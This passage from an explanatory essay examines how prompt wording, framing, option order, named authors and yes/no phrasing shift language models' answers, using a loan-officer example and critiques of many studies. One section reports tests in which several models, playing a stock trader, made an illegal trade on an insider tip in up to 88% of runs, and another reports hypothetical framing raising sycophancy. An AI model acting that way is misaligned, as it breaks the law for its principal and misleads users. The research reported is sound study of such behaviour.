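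When Hua and colleagues scored Gemma on ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead used Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare each written reply with the correct answer, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (They report that these scores still ranged over 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so the right figure is probably 1.7.) Scores on maths problems were steady even without a model as judge, because the scoring software could recognise equivalent expressions.

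The argument is convincing for average scores but much less convincing for single answers. People marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model per benchmark. For 27% of the questions, the replies were right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. The share was 48% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Any two templates would disagree less often than that, since testing 12 gives the outcome more chances to change.

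In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury measured the choice of answer and the form of the reply separately. Eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters sorted 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON with the category, a supporting quotation and three short phrases from the text. The researchers wrote a base prompt and three paraphrases, and ran each three times.

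Qwen2.5 7B chose the same category under the base prompt and a paraphrase for about 95% of items. Judging by repeated runs of the base prompt, about 2% of categories would have changed without any rewording, so rewording had a small effect on the choice. It affected the format of the reply far more. The software found valid JSON in 99% and 98% of replies to two of the prompts, but in only 31% of replies to each of the other two.

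The full prompts differ in a way that Maiti and Chowdhury don't discuss and that may have caused the failures. Both prompts that worked tell the model that the three phrases must be "a list". The two that failed require three distinct phrases but omit the word "list". In the researchers' example of a failure, Qwen wrote three phrases separated by commas but left out the square brackets that JSON needs for a list. The paraphrases were therefore not fully equivalent. But the missing word can't explain every result, since Llama 3 8B produced valid JSON 96% of the time with one of the prompts that omit "list" and 28% of the time with one that includes it.

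The officer can check a paraphrase for lost instructions by listing every requirement in the original prompt, such as the permitted answers and the currency, and ticking each one off in the new version.

### Keywords

It would help the officer to know in advance which words tend to produce steady answers. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for such words in 132,000 prompts. They took 12,000 instructions on topics such as coding, maths and creative writing, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times, twice in each of these ways:

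- with synonyms and a different sentence structure
- with irrelevant background added
- in another style, such as legal or casual language
- in vaguer terms, such as "roughly" or "if applicable"
- with typing errors and irregular spacing

Qwen-Plus answered all the prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100, mainly for accuracy and relevance. Each instruction thus had 11 scores, one for the original and ten for the rewrites. The researchers picked out the 3,247 instructions whose average score was above the median and whose standard deviation was below it. They then compared the words in this group with the words in all the other instructions, using a log odds ratio. In its usual form, the ratio for a word w is:

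score(w) = ln[(a + k) / (A − a + k)] − ln[(b + k) / (B − b + k)]

The word occurs a times among the A words of the selected group and b times among the B words of the rest. The constant k, here 0.01, avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A word that is three times as common in the selected group scores about 1.1. Rare words can score much higher by chance. If the two groups contained equal amounts of text, a word that appeared once in the selected group and never in the rest would score 4.6. The researchers estimated the uncertainty of the scores by resampling the data, which should reveal most of these chance high scores.

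Technical terms like "algorithm" and "protocol" scored highly, as did explicit directions like "compare and contrast". Xie and colleagues explain that technical terms narrow what a request can mean and explicit verbs specify what the answer should look like. For example, "Validate function parameters" is less ambiguous than "Check the inputs".

That may be right, but the word scores alone can't show it, because "algorithm" also reveals the topic. If Qwen-Plus is good at programming and Grok scores code consistently, programming words will score highly even if plainer words would work just as well.

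The researchers also report what they call a scaling law, in which instructions with higher average scores have lower variation:

average = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The relationship accounts for 70% of the differences in average score, but it is partly arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 20, the low score reduces the average from 90 to 83.6 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 20. Scores also can't go above 100, so the scores for an instruction that averages 98 have little room to vary. Grok also judged every answer against the original instruction, so an answer to a vaguer rewrite could lose marks for doing something the rewrite allowed.

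Xie and colleagues went beyond correlation by building a program that rewrites prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions. They tested it on 2,000 samples from each of six kinds of task. The table gives Grok's scores.

| Task | Average score, before and after | Standard deviation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 73.5, then 80.3 | 14.2, then 9.5 |
| Code | 77.2, then 83.2 | 13.0, then 7.7 |
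| Format conversion | 80.8, then 84.7 | 11.8, then 8.4 |
| Maths | 75.7, then 78.5 | 13.1, then 10.1 |
| Health and medicine | 83.5, then 81.5 | 8.7, then 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9, then 72.6 | 9.1, then 4.3 |

This is evidence that rewriting a prompt can make the answers more consistent. It doesn't show that the technical terms were responsible, because the program added terms, directions and formatting requirements together. The rewriting also changed some of the questions. In the paper's example, a request for a function that sorts a list became a request for one particular sorting method, QuickSort, so the answers naturally varied less. The creative writing scores show that narrowing a request can also make the answers worse, even as they become more alike.

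The officer could replace "Assess this applicant" with "Compare the monthly repayment with the applicant's income, then state whether the bank should approve the loan." This would probably produce more consistent decisions, partly because it tells the model what to base them on. The new prompt is an improvement if the bank's policy depends on that comparison, but if the policy gives more weight to missed payments, the model would consistently apply the wrong rule.

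### Synonyms and sentence structure in short answers

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tries to compare the effects of replacing words with synonyms and changing sentence structure in medical questions. The tests used samples of 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and five old models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and the medical model BioBERT. The share of valid replies fell by 2.4 to 3.2 points with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and by 4.6 to 5.8 points with changes of structure.

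Alkaeed concludes that sentence structure matters more than word choice, but the experiment is too weak to establish this. On 100 questions, a drop of 3 points is three replies, which could be chance. The two conditions also overlap, because his published procedure for changing the structure replaces medical terms with related ones and makes rephrasing the sentence optional. The synonym list replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. Alkaeed's conclusion refers to the falling figures as accuracy, but the paper defines them as the share of valid replies.

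Opinion questions may have no correct answer, so researchers measure only whether a model's answer stays the same when the wording changes. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. The models could answer only Yes, No or Neither, and the researchers turned random sampling off. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most consistent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to the wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent with itself but disagreed with the other models more often.

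Alhetelah and Ahmad suggest that a model's training and reasoning ability matter more than its size, but they can't settle this with five models that differ in all three respects. Their design also allows the answer Neither, and a model that chose it for every question would be perfectly consistent but useless. Consistency is therefore informative only alongside the share of questions that get a definite answer. The same would apply if the loan officer allowed a third answer such as REFER.

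### Which is larger and which is smaller

Suppose the bank has money for only one of two applicants. The officer could ask which is the safer risk or which is the greater risk. Unless the two are equally risky, a consistent model will name a different applicant for each question.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested ten models on factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. Three of their templates asked for the item with the highest value and three for the one with the lowest. They asked each question with the two names in both orders, so every pair appeared in 12 prompts. The models came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

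Their main results combine the two directions and measure what else influenced the answers. For each possible influence, they calculated a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(correct | the influence favours the right answer) / P(correct | it favours the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means that the influence made no difference. To separate the influences, the researchers used a subset of questions in which every combination of them was equally common. The order of the names had the strongest influence in every model. For Qwen3 1.7B the ratio was almost 2, so it was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. Fame had a weaker influence, with ratios of roughly 1.1 to 1.25. The weakest influence was a general association between a name and words like "longest", with ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15.

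Combining direction with order gives the officer a simple check. She can ask about applicants A and B in all four ways:

| Question | Order of names | A consistent model that prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| Which is the safer risk? | A, B | A |
| Which is the safer risk? | B, A | A |
| Which is the greater risk? | A, B | B |
| Which is the greater risk? | B, A | B |

A model that always picks the first name will answer A, B, A, B, while one that picks the more familiar name will give the same name all four times, whatever the question.

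The researchers also asked the models for each item's value separately. Comparing these numbers gave more accurate results than asking the models to compare the items directly. In direct comparisons, the smaller models often failed to use the values they could give, while the largest ones used them better. Written reasoning helped at every size. This suggests that the officer could ask for each applicant's chance of repaying in a separate prompt, then compare the two estimates with ordinary code. However, the advantage may not extend to loans, because a model may have learned a river's length but has to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying.

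### Repeatability and robustness

In the gene-selection test from *When Stability Fails*, where repeating a prompt gave nearly the same genes each time, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to choose the 20 most promising genes from a table of 127. The table gave the size of each gene's effect and the strength of the statistical evidence for it. Each model received each prompt ten times at temperature zero. Between two wordings, the overlap varied enormously:

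| Model | Genes chosen under both wordings | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17 of 20 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 | 3 of 20 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |

The Jaccard index is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. For Gemini 3, that is 3 out of 37.

The two wordings set different tasks, so these figures do not necessarily show that Claude was robust and Gemini was not. One is an instruction to use both effect size and statistical evidence, and the other is an instruction to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only for ties and near-ties. The paper acknowledges this difference in emphasis but still treats the result as prompt sensitivity.

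Gemini may have followed both instructions. With a prompt almost identical to the balanced one, it chose exactly the 20 genes with the strongest statistical evidence, so one would expect a very different list when effect size came first. Claude's unchanged list is more worrying. With that same prompt, it chose none of those 20 genes, and in another ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

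The officer can measure random variation by repeating a prompt, and robustness to wording by comparing true paraphrases, but neither test shows that the model is using the record. To check that, she needs a version of the prompt that ought to change the answer. If the model approves 8,000 for an applicant under all five wordings, she can raise the amount to 80,000. If the model still approves, it is consistent only because it is ignoring the amount.

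### Wording and behaviour

Wording can also affect whether a model obeys a rule. The evidence comes from two informal forum reports, so it deserves more caution than the published studies.

One test used a scenario in which the model acts as a stock trader for a struggling company and receives an illegal tip about a merger. The testers wrote 36 variations, changing names, formatting, sentence structure or the entire text, and ran each one 300 times on seven models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet never traded on the tip. The other four were Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Three of these traded on it in 0% of runs under the variation with the lowest rate and in 70% to 88% under the one with the highest. Changes of wording generally had the largest effect.

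Some of the variations changed more than the wording. In one complete rewrite, "a reliable source" became merely a contact, and the announcement was due the next day. Those details could matter to a trader weighing the risk. Changing only the company's name is a cleaner test. Llama 3.3 70B made the illegal trade in 43% of runs when it worked for Meridian Partners and 88% when it worked for Phoenix Asset Management, a tenfold difference in the odds. With 300 runs each, chance can't account for a gap of that size. The three models that always refused may have been robust to changes in wording, or the scenario may have been too far from the point at which they would make the trade for wording to matter.

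The other report, from mid-2026, examined which kinds of rewording affect such behaviour most. The testers used GPT-4o mini to produce 26 variations of each prompt, ranging from typing errors to changes of tone, sentiment and framing, and ran them on 14 models. They measured honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The results did not support their expectations that larger models would be steadier and that deeper changes would have larger effects.

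The clearest exception was hypothetical framing, which made models more sycophantic. The effect was larger in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that pattern. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed the scores of almost every model more than repeating the original prompt did, but the evidence was less clear for honesty and persuasion. The 26 variations and three tests gave 78 chances to find an effect, so about four would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if rewording did nothing. The experiment used only seven original prompts.

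There is little evidence about the effect of tone alone. Xie and colleagues included formal and casual rewrites but analysed them together with the other changes, and the forum test found no consistent effect of tone. The officer therefore has no good reason to expect a friendlier question to produce more approvals. She has reason to avoid presenting a real application as hypothetical, because "Suppose someone applied for this loan" might get a different answer from "Should the bank approve this loan?"

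## Framing a choice or an assessment

The loan officer can write that the applicant has an 80% chance of repaying or a 20% chance of not repaying. Both describe the same risk, but the first draws attention to repayment and the second to default. Psychologists were studying how such wording affects people decades before language models existed.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read about the lives each programme would save, and another group read about the deaths.

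| Version | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is |
| Loss | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do |

The gamble saves (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200 people on average, the same number as the sure option. The loss version has the same outcomes, because 400 deaths among 600 people leave 200 survivors. Yet 72% of people took the sure option in the gain version and only 22% took it in the loss version. *CogBias* (2026) reports that reviews of later experiments confirm the human framing effect and find it moderate in size.

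A person's attitude to risk can't justify both choices. Let u(n) be the value that somebody places on n survivors. Preferring the sure option in the gain version means that

u(200) > (1/3)u(600) + (2/3)u(0)

and preferring the gamble in the loss version means the opposite. A cautious person can consistently take the sure option both times, and a bold person can gamble both times, but switching breaks a rule called description invariance. Under this rule, preferences may depend on the outcomes but not on how somebody describes them. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment didn't catch any individual in a contradiction. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

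Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, and that each additional life makes less difference than the one before. Suppose that n lives count as √n. Saving 200 people for certain then counts as a gain of 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 counts as a gain of 8.2, so the sure option looks better. Losing 400 people for certain counts as a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 counts as a loss of 16.3, so the gamble looks better.

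Some critics reply that the two versions don't mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200, just as someone who says "I have ten dollars" may have twelve. If "400 people will die" likewise means at least 400, the sure option saves 200 or more people in one version and 200 or fewer in the other, so switching would be reasonable. Adding "exactly" to both sentences would remove this ambiguity. The objection is probably weaker for the loan, since few readers would take "an 80% chance" to mean at least 80%.

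### Gains and losses in language models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, credit Binz and Schulz (2023) with an early test that found a framing effect in GPT-3 on classic psychology problems. These problems appear in many books and articles, so they were probably in GPT-3's training data, and the model may have repeated the usual human answer without weighing the options.

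Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four scenarios, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and worded each as a gain and as a loss. In November 2026 they ran six models without a separate reasoning step. In some runs, the model could first choose up to four of seven cards with more information, such as the cost or the worst case. The table shows the share of runs in which the model took the sure option without cards, and the gap between the two wordings in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

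| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |

It is unclear whether more information protects most models from framing, because the cards mostly gave reasons against the gamble and could have pushed models towards the sure option without making them any less sensitive to the wording. GPT-4o-mini fits neither explanation, since under loss wording it gambled more often with four cards than with two. The prompts with cards also had an extra step, which may account for some of the initial drop.

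The four new scenarios kept some details of the original disease problem. All of them used the number 600, and two kept the one-third chance. With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took the sure option in at least 96.7% of runs in every scenario except the outbreak worded as deaths, where they took it in 73% and 66% of runs respectively. This scenario is the closest to the original. The models may have recognised it or reacted to the mention of people dying, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. But recognising the disease problem can't explain everything, because without cards the models also gambled when the loss was equipment or forest.

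#### Are reasoning models immune?

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between amounts of money. To limit memorisation, the researchers used problems similar to the classic ones but not identical. Conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, unlike reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People were also less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, which surprised the researchers.

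Their measure may explain the surprise. If p is the share of runs in which a model picks a given option, they calculate

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

This scoring rule gives a perfect score to a model that always picks one option in the gain version and the other in the loss version. That makes sense if the loss version turns every win into a loss of the same size, because a model that maximises its expected payoff should then switch. But the two versions have different outcomes, whereas the disease problem describes the same outcomes in different words. Somebody who always prefers the less risky option would score as inconsistent, while somebody who avoids risk with gains and takes it with losses, as prospect theory predicts, would score as consistent.

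Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, got a less reassuring result for reasoning models. Working from GPT-5 drafts, they wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law. The scenarios were new, so any given one is unlikely to have been in the training data. Each came in versions such as "80% chance of success" and "20% chance of not succeeding", and seven models had to advise yes, no or uncertain.

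The advice changed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a smaller test of three models with more conversational prompts, the advice differed between two runs of the same version 7.1% of the time and between runs of opposite versions 34.3% of the time, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice changed less often in this test, in 14.1% of cases, so its sensitivity to framing depends on how the prompt is worded.

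Gemini 2.5 Pro may have seemed immune to framing in Ge and colleagues' tests because their problems listed amounts and probabilities from which a model could calculate an expected payoff. Most of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios don't say how much the person values success or fears failure, so a model can't make that calculation and has more room to respond to the tone of the description.

The advice switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. In 1,301 of the 2,153 changes, it was uncertain under the gain wording and no under the loss wording, and in another 681 it went from yes to uncertain. So 92% of all changes were a single step towards no when the prompt stated the chance of failure. If a bank sends uncertain cases to a human and automatically declines those marked no, a change from uncertain to no means that nobody reviews the application.

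### Loaded words

A word can also carry approval or disapproval. *The power of moral words* (Capraro and Vanzo, 2019) tested this on people with a version of the dictator game, in which each of 567 players decided alone whether to keep $0.50 or let a stranger have it. The instructions for the six groups differed in one word. For example, some players chose between "steal" and "don't steal", and others between "boost" and "don't boost", where boosting meant giving the stranger the money.

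The share who let the stranger have the money was 29.5% with "steal" and 5.0% with "boost". "Steal" had a significantly stronger effect than any other word. The four words in between ("take", "demand", "donate" and "give") didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that every change of tone matters.

To explain the results, Capraro and Vanzo had 221 other people rate each action from extremely wrong to extremely right. They converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated

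polarisation = rating of the generous action − rating of the selfish action

The larger this difference was for a word, the more often players in the first experiment had been generous. An increase of 1 in the difference multiplied the odds of generosity by about nine (e^2.218). This fits the idea that people weigh how right or wrong an action sounds against what it costs them.

The amounts of money were the same for everyone, but the wording may have changed other facts about the choice. "Steal" implies that the money already belongs to the stranger, while "boost" implies that it doesn't, so a player who respects property could reasonably act differently. Similarly, if the officer writes that an applicant "defaulted" when the record shows "missed payments: 1", she changes the tone and also adds a factual claim.

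Similar problems affect the evidence for language models. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on two-way choices about court cases, medical priorities, conflicting duties and moral dilemmas. The cases came from published datasets, which the models could have seen in training, but the framed versions were new. The study compared how often the models' choices flipped after framing with how often they flipped after an ordinary paraphrase.

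| What the frame stressed | Flip rate with framing | Flip rate with a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Certain values, such as safety or freedom | 36.3% to 47.2% | 18.0% to 21.5% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 23.0% to 37.9% | 15.9% to 23.3% |
| Vivid detail | 8.6% to 17.4% | 11.3% to 18.5% |

Vivid language flipped the model's choice no more often than a paraphrase did. Stressing values roughly doubled the flip rate, but Hwang and colleagues wrote those versions, unlike the paraphrases, to favour whichever option the model had first rejected. Some rewrites also seem to change the facts. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which gives a moderator less reason to remove it.

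### Attributing a text to different authors

A prompt can also frame a text by naming its author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. The same four models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0% to 100%. Each model rated every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with different authors, including "a person", "a person from China", "a person from the USA" and particular language models, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Because the statements were new and the researchers changed only the named author, recall of a known problem is unlikely to explain differences between the ratings.

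When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writing model and rating model. Naming a person from China as the author lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, which comes from a Chinese company. Its average fell by 6.2 points over all topics and by 24.4 points on international politics. On that topic, agreement fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2, 2.6 for o3-mini and 4.5 for Mistral, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. Telling models that another language model had written a statement changed the averages by less than one point.

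Some individual ratings changed much more than the averages did. DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when attributed to "a person from China". Ratings also fell for statements attributed to Americans. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA".

An author's identity can be relevant evidence, as when an applicant gives her own account of a missed payment. But the statements in this experiment were opinions that included their arguments, and an author's nationality is weak evidence of whether an argument is sound. If anything, a Chinese author who defends Taiwan's sovereignty contradicts China's official position, which might suggest sincerity.

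The models' explanations point to a different problem. DeepSeek Reasoner's objection was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, and Grok 2's was that the healthcare statement didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale argue that the models judged each statement from the viewpoint they expected its author to have. If so, the models were asked whether they agreed with a statement but assessed whether it suited its author. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but here they match the pattern of the scores. The officer should therefore leave out the summary author's nationality.

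### Yes, no and agreement

"Should the bank approve this loan?" and "Should the bank decline this loan?" call for opposite answers. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, is responding to something other than the applicant. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which is called acquiescence bias, so researchers have looked for the same bias in language models.

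*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models in English, German and Polish and found no general tendency to agree. In English, replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes/no question raised the number of answers on the "no" side by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) compared two-way answers with answers on a continuous scale, and also found a lean towards negative answers when models judged value statements and the sentiment of texts. Correcting simulated survey respondents for the human tendency to agree could therefore make the results worse.

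Studies of practical tasks also show asymmetries. *Framing Matters* cites two. *Yes is Harder than No* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied yes/no framing across a range of ordinary applications. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave LLM judges positive and negative versions of the same question.

But some results suggest a lean towards yes. In *FramingQA* (2026), most models were more accurate on questions whose correct answer was yes. The same tests varied whether the question hinted at an answer. Accuracy was 55% to 62% with neutral questions, 70% to 90% when the wording hinted at the right answer, and 48% to 62% when it hinted at a wrong one. The improvement doesn't show better knowledge, since a model that simply follows hints will be right whenever the hint is. Misleading wording affected larger models less.

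A short tag at the end of a question, as in "The bank should approve this loan, right?", also invites agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested such tags on 106 models with 20 everyday decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a phone, and asked about both options each time to detect models that endorse whichever option the user mentions. The tag had about the same effect on matters of taste as on consequential choices.

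The officer can make the same check with her two questions. Suppose a model says yes to "approve" in 60% of runs and yes to "decline" in 55% (invented figures). The two should add up to 100%, so the extra 15 points indicate a lean towards yes. Going by the majority answer, she would have approved the loan if she had asked only the first question and declined it if she had asked only the second. The total doesn't identify the cause of the lean, because a yes can reflect the verdict, the word itself or its place before "no" in the prompt (*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, 2026). Repeating both questions with "no" listed first would show how much of the lean comes from position.

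## Framing in moral judgements

People who agree on every fact may still disagree on a moral question, such as whether a loan officer should waive the late fee for a customer who missed a payment because he was paying for his father's funeral. Unlike a prediction about whether a borrower will repay, a moral judgement can't be checked against an eventual outcome. Researchers therefore usually test models for consistency instead of accuracy, as they do with opinion questions.

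Consistency is a lower standard than correctness, but a researcher can use it to detect an error without settling the moral question, because two contradictory verdicts on the same case can't both be right.

### MoralChoice

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) developed an early method for this. Its survey, MoralChoice, has 687 scenarios in which one of two actions is clearly better and 680 in which neither is. In one of the clear scenarios, a driver can slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one of the ambiguous ones, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The survey is still in use, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses it to measure how often two models make the same moral choices.

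Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario to 28 models in six forms, using three templates with the two actions in each order. One template asked for a letter, another for the preferred action repeated in full, and the third for a yes or no to whether one action is preferable to the other. The researchers sampled several answers to each form and used fixed rules to work out which action each answer favoured.

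If p is the share of answers that favour one of the actions, its entropy measures the model's uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if the model always picks the same action and 1 if it is evenly split. A model can be evenly split overall because it is undecided or because it follows the form of the question, so the researchers separate the two. They average H(p) over the six forms to get the uncertainty within a form. They also calculate a consistency score, which is 1 when all the forms produce the same p and falls as the forms diverge. The quantities fit together as follows:

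H(average p) = average H(p) + (1 − consistency)

Two invented models show the difference:

| Model | Action 1 chosen when listed first | Action 1 chosen when listed second | Overall | Uncertainty within a form | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In the clear scenarios, most models chose the action that common sense favours. Some were uncertain even in these, either because their answers changed with the form of the question or because they were uncertain under every form. Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios, but a few had clear preferences. GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed with one another especially often.

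The overall percentage depends on how much weight each form gets. Scherrer and colleagues weighted all six equally and acknowledge that this is the analyst's choice. If two thirds of real users listed action 1 first, the second model in the table would appear to prefer that action 67% of the time.

Many other studies used only one presentation. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements can't be upheld. That conclusion is fair for studies with a single layout, but MoralChoice averages over both orders, which at least cancels a simple preference for whichever option comes first.

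### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

If a model answers no to "Should she waive the fee?", it may think that she should leave things as they are, or it may simply favour the word "no". Psychologists call a preference for harm through inaction over comparable harm through action omission bias. To separate it from a preference for "no", researchers also have to ask the question the other way round. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call while your roommate has a serious problem:

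| Tendency | Do you leave the call to help? | Do you stay on the call rather than help? |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers inaction | No | Yes |
| Prefers "no" | No | No |

Suppose a model says "yes" to leaving in 20% of runs and "yes" to staying in 30% (invented figures). Judged on the first question alone, the model appears to favour staying 80% of the time. Averaging over both questions gives (80 + 30) / 2 = 55%, a slight preference for staying, the inaction option. The two "yes" rates should add up to 100% but reach only 50%, so the model has a large bias towards answering "no".

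*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares people with models from the GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 families. The first study gave 22 dilemmas to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, and they endorsed inaction more often when a moral rule conflicted with the greater overall benefit.

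A second study, with 474 people, confirmed the stronger omission bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike the people, were biased towards answering "no", so these models' advice reversed when the question was reversed. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases: the model before fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), the chatbot version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the chatbot version had strong biases and the other two did not. This suggests that chatbot training caused the biases in Llama, but the comparison did not include other model families.

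The lean towards "no" is clearly an inconsistency, because no moral position supports both leaving the call and staying on it. The omission bias may not be one. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die will prefer inaction in many dilemmas and can do so under every wording. Models' answers may reflect this position more strongly than most people's do.

### Everyday quarrels, retold

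The study of moral judgements by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, discussed earlier, used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The posts date from January to March 2025, so the models are less likely to have trained on them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 11 altered versions of every post. Three had surface edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two retold the post, one in the first person without any reference to Reddit and one in the third person about "the main person". The other six contained a sentence intended to shift the blame.

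Four models then chose one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there isn't enough information. This produced 129,156 judgements of altered posts. The researchers compared each judgement with the model's most common verdict across three runs on the original post.

| Model | Surface edits | Retellings | Sentences about blame | Any disagreement in three identical runs |
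|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits had no more effect than random variation. Their comparison understates the effect of the edits, because the measure of random variation in the last column counts any disagreement among three runs, while a flip is one new run that departs from the usual verdict. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, the comparable figure is between a third and two thirds of the published one, or at most 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek V3. Surface edits therefore probably did change some verdicts, except perhaps in DeepSeek V3.

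The effect of the retellings is well above the noise in every model, but point of view may not be the main cause. The original posts were already in the first person, yet retelling them in the first person flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third person. Most of the effect therefore appeared without a change in point of view.

The first-person retelling also ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and the researchers gave the models new instructions and answer labels to match. Someone can be at fault without being an asshole, for example by accidentally knocking over a vase. Some of the flips may therefore be reasonable answers to a different question.

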